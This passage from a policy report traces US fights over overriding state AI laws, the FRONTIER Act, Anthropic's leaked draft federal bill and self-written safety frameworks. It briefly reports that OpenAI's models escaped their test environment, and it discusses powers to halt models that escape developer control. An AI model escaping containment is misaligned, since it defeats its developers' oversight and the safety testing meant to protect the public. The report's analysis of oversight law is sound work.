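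Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal a poison pill, and Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that it had nothing to do with defense. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for it. The final bill did not include the proposal.

### Why did the industry lose?

The largest technology companies were spending record sums on lobbying in 2025, and the president, the House majority leader and the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee all took their side. But the companies' opponents also had access without having to buy it, because a senator will take a call from her own state's governor whether or not anyone has donated to her campaign. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, asked Congress to drop the ban on state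 AI laws, as did forty attorneys general from both parties. More than 260 state legislators also objected, and Quinlan reports that they called the ban "reckless".

Child-safety groups and parents made it hard for either party to defend the ban in public. Some conservatives, including Senator Josh Hawley and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, distrusted the technology companies more than they disliked regulation. The industry was also divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called the ten-year moratorium too blunt.

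The industry also lacked the advantage that Leech and colleagues found for defenders of existing policy. Developers had held it in state capitols, where they wanted no law, but in Congress it belonged to the states, whose laws already existed. The industry could not expect the quiet kind of favor that McKay studied either, because by late June the ban was widely known in Washington.

These explanations overlap, and two defeats are too few to rank them. The defeats do show that the side with the most lobbyists does not always get the text it wants.

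### What the president could do alone

Trump turned to an executive order, which he signed on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal state laws, so he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws. Quinlan reported that a draft leaked three weeks before the signing already contained the task force and the funding threat.

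David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had pushed for the order. He had hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in 2024. If the fundraiser helped him get the job, then political money bought much more than a meeting, because Sacks could work on the text himself. But he had also supported Trump publicly and had a large following, and presidents commonly give jobs to such allies.

In the order, Trump also asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to recommend a law to Congress that would not override state laws on child safety or on states' own purchases of AI, the kinds of law that had made the moratorium hard to defend. In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations that Congress override state laws that place undue burdens on AI but leave room for ordinary state powers such as protecting children. The governors and child-safety groups had shown the White House which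 exemptions a bill would need, though they hadn't written the order or the recommendations.

Even without a lawsuit, the order had by then played a part in the rewriting of New York's and Colorado's laws.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt to pair an override with federal safety rules. Trahan joined the negotiations to give the effort bipartisan legitimacy, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both sit on the House subcommittee that handles commerce, but neither holds a leadership post on the full committee, so they could write a bill but not schedule a vote on it.

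They published a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with four cosponsors. It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also included outside audits and whistleblower protections.

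A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the draft didn't distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal version, but state legislatures could not have added to it. The draft would also have overridden California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on labelling AI-generated content, without a federal replacement.

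Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. But the official file of the 269-page draft bill, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), is time-stamped 9:26 a.m. on June 2, so its text can't have come from a document published that day or from meetings later in the week. OpenAI may have talked to the sponsors earlier, but Altman's visit that week isn't evidence that it did.

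Events better explain the timing. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement, above all among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. Two days before the draft appeared, the press was reporting that Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The White House still doubted any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

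### Who objected?

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, which makes it seem unlikely that any one of them wrote it.

Safety groups liked the bill's duties but objected to its override of state laws. Brad Carson co-founded Public First Action and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. He told Roll Call that the bill would turn the minimum protections set by the states into a federal maximum. His group had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to loss of control over AI but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

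Trahan also faced criticism within her own party. In *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which House Democrats had set up, said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the civil society, industry, labor and academic organisations it had consulted thought the draft could not be a basis for talks.

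Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing because it overrode so many state laws. His verdict is useful because the sponsors then changed the part he objected to.

### Seven weeks later

Obernolte introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, with Trahan among its five cosponsors. It is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers only the part of the June draft that concerns frontier models and sets three tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report safety incidents and publish a report with each new model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three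 years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether they are keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

The override in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is narrower. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States may still protect minors, regulate people who use AI, apply general laws and set rules for their own purchases. California's law on training data and state protections for whistleblowers should survive because neither falls within the three areas.

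Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that collects such praise, attributes the narrower override to seven weeks of feedback from interested groups. Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments for that bill's sponsors and now works for Encode, credited the new bill's drafters with "taking feedback seriously". A staff member at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, described "substantial engagement".

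These groups clearly had access, and the override changed in the direction they wanted. But the release is a politician's selection of friendly comments to promote her bill, and nobody has published the groups' proposals beside the bill's text, as was done with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047. Philanthropic grants pay for much of this kind of advocacy, so money helped put informed people in touch with the sponsors' aides, but it is much harder to argue that money bought them a hearing. Trahan needed Democratic votes, so she had reason to listen to anyone who could explain why so few Democrats liked the June draft.

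One idea in the FRONTIER Act, the use of licensed private verifiers for AI, does look traceable to its advocates. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted such verifiers since 2025, including in a California bill, and its chief executive praised the act for adopting them. The June draft already had a section on "independent verification organization" audits, so the idea reached the sponsors before the public comment period, either from Fathom or from another supporter.

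The bill's definitions are numbered, but other clauses refer to them by letter. The definition of a frontier model is number 12 but appears elsewhere as "subsection (l)", the twelfth letter, and that of a very large developer is number 22 but appears as "(v)". Somebody evidently converted an earlier draft with lettered definitions into the House's format and missed the cross-references. The members' own aides or an outside group could have written that draft.

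### What else is in the text?

Several details favor developers. The official who runs the system may raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, much as Anthropic asked in 2024 that a state agency be allowed only to narrow SB 1047. Verifiers' reports are exempt from public records requests, and people harmed by a model that a verifier approved can sue the verifier only for willful misconduct. The commerce secretary may order a company to stop developing or using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but no one in the federal government, including the president, may restrict a model on that ground in any other way.

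Other provisions of the bill are tougher than any state law. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day, which could soon exceed the states' caps. Unlike California's law, the bill counts theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model as safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, so a company seeking to keep California's narrower definition did not get its way. In the week the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited the escape in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

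The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws goes further than it appears to. It has no end date, whereas the version in the June draft would have expired after three years. It also covers every AI developer, including those too small to have any duties under the act, so states could not require safety disclosures from those small developers either. The override would take effect when the president signed the bill, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. AVERI asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

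The meaning of "new" could also be disputed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. A lawyer for California could answer that SB 53 predates the bill and imposes nothing new. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, a court would probably have to decide.

### Two proposals that keep state laws

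Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, pressed House leaders in September to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On November 19, each put forward a proposal that would leave stricter state laws in force. Trahan's was a revision of the FRONTIER Act. Beyer's was an outline for a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, put forward with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

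The outline would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Republican governors had made much the same argument against the moratorium.

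Beyer said he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on the text from "experts and safety leaders". This seems to favor the safety groups over the companies. Anthropic has also published its own federal bill, so the sponsors will have ready-made text available.

In less than six months, Trahan had gone from backing a broad override of state laws to backing no override of the stricter ones. The safety groups' campaign against her draft may have changed her position, but so may her Democratic colleagues, the escape of OpenAI's models or the midterm elections. If her party was about to control the House, she no longer needed a compromise that Republican leaders would accept.

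### One rule for the country

The case for a single national rule doesn't depend on who is paying to make it. A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so one state's rule affects people who don't vote there. Federal agencies know more than any state about weapons and cyberattacks, much of it from classified sources, and it makes more sense for one government to order a dangerous model shut down than for fifty to do so. States introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that states still disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover.

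This argument is stronger for AI regulation in general than for the frontier safety laws, because the three that exist are so similar that a company that complies with the strictest can largely comply with all of them. Unlike a federal floor, a federal ceiling would stop states from setting stricter rules, which would most benefit the companies those rules would cover. It would also move the whole dispute to Washington, where the large AI companies already have hundreds of lobbyists.

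An executive may well hold both motives sincerely. The amount of regulation a bill would put in place of the state laws it overrides helps to tell the two apart.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | For how long | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House version (May 2025) | Most regulation of AI | 10 years | None |
| Moratorium, Cruz–Blackburn deal (June 2025) | Most regulation of AI, with partial exemptions for child safety and likenesses | 5 years | None |
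| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Safety frameworks, audits, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | No end date | Frameworks that meet federal minimums, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | None that are stricter | Not applicable | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency orders |

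The moratorium included no national rule, so the need for uniform rules was a weak argument for it. Some of its backers made a different argument, which they sincerely believed, that AI needed no rules for a decade. The FRONTIER Act is much easier to defend on its merits, because in most respects it would require more of the biggest developers than state laws do.

Its remaining weakness is enforcement. States that join the system may sue the largest developers for failing to cooperate with their verifiers, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case until the federal one ended. If an administration deliberately brought a weak case, a state could do little about it. The state also could no longer pass a stronger law in the same area.

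### A Democratic Congress

Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If H.R. 9925 doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

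Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Scalise will no longer control which bills reach the House floor. Companies that built relationships with both men will have to start again with their successors, as business donors usually do when committee seats change hands.

Trump will still be able to veto a bill, and he has repeatedly asked for one that overrides state law. Democrats are unlikely to have the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto and pass a federal minimum that states could exceed, but he needs Democratic votes to pass a standard that states couldn't exceed. Any deal will therefore probably depend on details that few voters will follow, such as which subjects the override of state law covers, when it starts and whether it expires. State laws stay in force until a deal passes, so the companies that want them overridden need a federal bill more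 than their opponents do.

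## What happened when Anthropic wrote its own federal bill?

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a complete draft of a federal AI safety law. Hall and Deardorff's subsidy model, in which lobbyists do part of a friendly legislator's work, predicts this kind of help. Outsiders rarely get to read what lobbyists hand over, but Politico published this confidential draft on October 16.

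### From a policy paper to a bill

The draft grew out of the Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for federal law that Anthropic published in June. Chen (2026) reports in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article for the Chinese technology site Huxiu, that the company had been lobbying for bills in Congress and the states since June.

After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that federal policymakers had wanted to know what the framework "could look like in bill form". He said the company put its ideas into legislative language and shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices that have been working on these issues", but he didn't say which ones. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

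The text was clearly a lawyer's working copy. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each of the bill's 37 pages is marked "Privileged & Confidential" and "Attorney Work Product", with a note that it was last edited on September 29. The findings section is empty, the penalties are blank, and the drafters had not settled on a name. Anthropic's name appears nowhere, so if a member had introduced the text, readers could not have learned from it where it came from.

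Anthropic confirmed on the day of the leak that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports.

### What the draft would do

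The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator of the most powerful AI models. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. It also has a revenue test of $500 million. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and hire outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days.

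Under the leaked bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

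The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act as published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The entries for the draft come from Rijo, Stanciuc and Chen, and from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
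| Harm that justifies blocking a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same numbers, with a longer list of causes |
| Who can block it | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce asks | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards |
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Must get a license from Commerce |
| Who pays evaluators | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result | The developer, under independence rules that Commerce writes |
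| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State rules displaced | Disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation, plus any power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits |
| Updating the standards | Only Congress can do it | Commerce reviews its rules for safety frameworks every year |

Under Anthropic's bill, states would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI, but California, New York and Illinois would lose the core of their frontier safety laws. Developers in New York and Illinois would have five times as long to report an incident, a change Anthropic had also sought in California in 2024. Anthropic had publicly supported the Illinois law, including the audits, only months before it circulated the bill that would displace that law.

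### Would a dangerous model be harder to stop?

Safety advocates' main complaint was that the draft could leave the government with less power to stop a dangerous model than it has now. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can issue an order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute post, the first order lasts 45 days and the penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million a day.

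Anthropic's draft also allows a first suspension of 45 days, but only after Commerce has won in court. Hashim explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

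That last objection is fairly weak, because a judge who had already found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths would hardly need to be told to consider them. The burden on Commerce is a better criticism. The department would have to gather expert evidence about a model it didn't build and convince a judge who had probably never handled such a case, all while the model was still in use.

Under Anthropic's draft, federal officials outside Commerce would be no worse off than under the FRONTIER Act, which also makes the department's procedure the only federal route. The bigger difference is that Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to block one.

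Critics also disliked the provisions on evaluators. Both texts let developers pay the people who check them, as companies pay their financial auditors. But the FRONTIER Act licenses its verifiers, and Commerce must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned the developer. Anthropic's draft does not license evaluators. Charlie Bullock, who had praised the FRONTIER Act highly, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

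Chen first objects on business grounds. The June framework would cover only companies that pass the computing threshold and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research. Chen counts five such companies and argues that they could comply most cheaply, while later entrants would face high costs. This is a reasonable worry about a developer writing its own rules, though small companies would escape the main duties until they grew. Chen also notes that no AI accident disclosed so far has reached the draft's threshold for harm. However, the threshold covers harm that a model threatens to do, so a model could in principle meet it without having hurt anyone.

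Hashim grants that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. It has good provisions on developers' security, and it addresses models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. He still judges it much weaker overall, which he attributes to Anthropic trying to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. This is a plausible motive for wanting a judge to approve any shutdown the Commerce Department orders. It would also have been a respectable argument to make in public, since a president could abuse a power to shut down one company's product.

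### What Anthropic conceded

In reply to the main criticisms, Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the draft to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. According to Stanciuc, the company admitted that its wording on state law was "not precise enough".

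Cimino defended the court's role in blocking models, comparing it with urgent action against workplace or chemical hazards. He said the power to halt a model needed protection from abuse, but accepted that too strict a standard would make it useless. He offered no new wording. He said the numbers for deaths and damage came from California law, but it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

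Mowshowitz was unconvinced. He pointed out that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so Cimino's comparison supports a faster procedure than the one in Anthropic's draft. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. By his account, the government has already done this informally with Anthropic's Fable 5, and a formal procedure would be better for everyone.

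Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later distanced himself from the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports his account of December 7. He said some congressional offices had asked for language that reflected Anthropic's approach, but his team went further than it was supposed to, turning legislative concepts into a complete document and writing the section on state law too broadly. He also said that he had not read the document and that the company's position on regulation had not changed.

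In October the company had called the same text "sensible policies" and a translation of its framework. In both accounts the offices asked for help, but the accounts differ on whether the company meant what the draft said. By December Amodei had good reason to blame his staff, but admitting that he hadn't read his company's proposed law is embarrassing for a chief executive, which makes that part of the story easier to believe.

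### Was it a legislative subsidy?

Anthropic's bill was clearly a subsidy to Congress in one sense, because the company's lawyers did work that congressional staff would otherwise have had to do or go without. But the subsidy model also makes more specific predictions, and the evidence on them is mixed.

The model predicts that lobbyists give this help to allies. Cimino said only that the offices had been working on AI safety, which doesn't show that they agreed with Anthropic about it. He also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't limit state or federal regulation, and that Anthropic needed to address their concerns. The broad override of state law may therefore have been a concession to members who disagreed with Anthropic, which would be closer to bargaining than to subsidy.

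It is somewhat clearer whether the offices requested the draft. Cimino and Amodei both say the offices did, but both work for Anthropic, and without the offices' names nobody can check their account with the offices. The claim is believable because few congressional offices have anyone who could write such a bill. It also matches Ellis and Groll's prediction that short-staffed policymakers will get lobbyists to do their work. If Amodei is right that the offices wanted some language and received a whole bill, Anthropic's staff decided many details that nobody had asked them to decide, including how much state law to override, the question that has divided Congress most.

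A request from the offices would also weaken any claim that Anthropic bought this access. The company spends millions of dollars on lobbying and gives millions more to an advocacy group, but an office that wants to know how a rule would work has reason to ask a company that trains frontier models, whatever it has spent. Anthropic paid for the lawyers' time, but there is no evidence that its spending led to the invitation.

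Anthropic's draft had no sponsor when it leaked, and in December Amodei still described it as something short of a formal bill. Some of its terms match those of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Both set a first suspension of 45 days, require assessments about every six months, and give evaluators 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act came out two months before the date on Anthropic's draft, so if anyone copied these terms, it was probably Anthropic. The draft seems to work like a set of amendments to the FRONTIER Act that move the power to block models from the secretary to a judge and remove the licensing of evaluators.

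Anthropic may have had more influence through the framework it published openly. The framework came out about a week after the Great American AI Act draft and would let federal agencies halt or withdraw AI systems that failed safety standards, according to Parameter's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Threatens Global Security Like Nuclear Arms*. That draft covered developers based on revenue alone. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, the bill had added a power to halt models and a test based on $1 billion of AI spending.

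The order of events is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the bill, but the evidence is weak. The bill counts the $1 billion over three years and requires revenue as well, whereas the framework counts it over one year and treats it as an alternative to revenue. Critics of New York's law had already noticed that a revenue test misses rich companies with nothing to sell, and anyone worried about a dangerous model might independently think of a power to switch it off. If Parameter described the framework correctly, Anthropic's September draft was more cautious than its public position in June, because it gave a judge a role in switching a model off.

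### What publication changed

Without the leak, the public would have learned very little about the draft. A complete lobbying report from Anthropic could have listed AI safety as an issue without including the draft's text or naming the offices that received it. McKay's work suggests that legislative favors are easiest to win when few people are watching, and the draft's override of state law was a few passages in a confidential document.

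Once the text was public, Bullock, Calvin and others criticized it in detail over a weekend. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state law within three days. That promise is the clearest effect of publication, although it was only a promise and covered only the company's own proposal. Unlike most opponents of microlegislation, the critics knew exactly what to compare, because they had spent the summer working on the FRONTIER Act.

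The leak's effect on Congress is harder to judge. The two November proposals from Trahan, Beyer and their colleagues took the opposite position from Anthropic's draft on state law, the part of the draft that drew the most criticism. The leak may have made overriding state law harder to defend, but so did the election and months of pressure from safety groups. Any member who now introduced a bill close to Anthropic's text would also have to explain where it came from.

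Publishing the draft may also have helped opponents of strong rules. Mowshowitz worried that lawmakers would treat it as a starting point for later bargaining. A member who thinks the FRONTIER Act goes too far can now point out that the developer best known for its concern about safety was willing to accept less.

Anthropic has since made its case more openly. On November 30, Amodei posted a letter on his website setting out five areas of federal regulation he favors, some of which the company says it already follows voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the letter got a chilly reception outside the company. A week after posting it, Amodei said he would personally join the company's lobbying in Washington and the states in the coming months, and that he had already talked with governors about AI laws. Lobbying reports may not mention his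 meetings, so the public may learn less about them than it learned about the draft.

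## Why do most of these laws rest on safety plans that developers write themselves?

Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act and the three enacted state laws all rely on safety frameworks that the largest developers write themselves. Anthropic had published such a framework two years before any state required one, but the history only partly supports the natural suspicion that companies persuaded lawmakers to turn their own practices into law.

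### Three laws, one template

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely match California's enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). All three use California's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. They list the same ten topics for a framework to address, such as how the developer defines a dangerous capability and protects its models' weights. All require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

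| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits a year later |
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Required outside check | None | None | Annual audit by a firm the developer hires |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who sets the schedule for reporting risks from models used internally | The developer, if reasonable | The developer and the state together | The developer and the state together |
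| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for those fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

These laws punish a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so a company that promises less takes less legal risk. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

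The Illinois audit has the same limitation. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether companies comply "with their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights puts it, so a company that followed a weak plan would pass.

California took up auditing again in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029. Both cover audits that companies need to comply with state law. SB 53 doesn't require any audits, so California has begun to regulate auditors whom its frontier developers have no duty to hire. OpenAI supported the two laws, while the Business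 Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them.

Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so their shared template works almost as a national standard. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois then borrowed from it, so the three states did not choose the same design independently.

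### Where the safety framework came from

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. That September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

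That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework that identified when a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below that point. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds.

California's legislators acknowledged this history in the findings at the start of SB 53, writing that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported consistently enough. New York's legislators repeated the passage almost word for word. All three laws also let a developer meet its duty to report on a new model by including the information in a system card, a document that many developers already published with each release.

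Unlike the Seoul pledge, the state laws don't require a developer's framework to include a point at which the developer will stop. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds and considers them when deciding whether to deploy a model. New York's legislators had passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk, but Hochul's rewrite removed it.

### Why lawmakers adopted it

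Companies supplied the template for these laws, but others promoted it too. ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's policy and urged other developers to adopt similar policies. SB 1047 already required developers to write their own safety plans when Wiener introduced it in February 2024, five months before Anthropic asked for changes. Safety advocates were among the bill's sponsors.

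Safety advocates and developers agreed early that companies should write the plans, but disagreed about what outside checks the laws should include. Legislators dropped a proposed state agency from SB 1047 after Anthropic asked them to, and removed audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. The companies' influence is therefore easier to see in the removal of these checks than in the requirement to write safety plans, although the governors of California and New York had their own reasons for wanting lighter laws.

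Money probably had little to do with the origin of the idea that developers should write their own safety plans. Governments invited companies to the White House and to Seoul because the companies were building the models, and would have invited them regardless of their political donations. Philanthropic money paid for some of the advocates who took the idea to Sacramento, but Wiener seems to have already wanted a safety law.

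A second possibility is that legislators lacked the knowledge to write technical rules, and they can also have little time to do it. The LegiScan record shows that Illinois's SB 315 sat idle for about a year under the title "Business-Tech", until its sponsor filed four amendments between May 11 and May 21, 2026. The Senate passed it on May 21. Nobody could have worked out safe limits for frontier models in ten days, but a senator's staff could adapt California's law in that time.

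Lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because legislators can pay for expertise. The agency proposed in SB 1047 would have given California its own experts, and New York now charges large developers to fund the office that will administer its law. A state that gives up the chance to hire experts will keep needing the companies' help. A more basic problem, which money could not quickly solve, was that even specialists in 2024 and 2025 had no agreed test for when a model became too dangerous to release.

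One argument for developer-written plans is that flexible rules suit a fast-changing field. A safety test written into a statute might be useless within a year, whereas a developer can revise its plan in days. California's legislators cited the rapid pace of change in their findings and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The argument is a good one, and regulators in other dangerous industries accept it. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators write their own "safety case" for each installation.

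But a British operator can't run the installation until the regulator accepts its safety case, whereas no official in California, New York or Illinois can reject a safety framework as inadequate. The need for flexibility explains why legislators let companies write the plans, but not why they gave nobody the power to reject one. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described his expanded bill as following the "trust, but verify" approach of Newsom's expert working group. The final bill, two months later, included less verification than the July version.

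### Who gets heard after a law passes?

Influence over the agencies that carry out a law is in one way easier to study than influence over legislators. A federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before it publishes the final rule, so researchers can compare what people asked for with what changed.

In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other kinds of commenters. Businesses also sent more than half of the comments.

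This is evidence that businesses get more of what they ask for, but it doesn't show that they buy it. Sending a comment is free, and a company may know better than anyone else that a rule won't work. Tran and colleagues' review of more recent research also suggests caution, since agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. But a study of written comments doesn't capture what companies said before the agency proposed the rule.

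Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2021) found a less visible way for money to affect rulemaking. They matched federal comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants that companies' charitable foundations made to nonprofits. Shortly after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, that nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more than other nonprofits' comments on the same rule did. When a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's comments.

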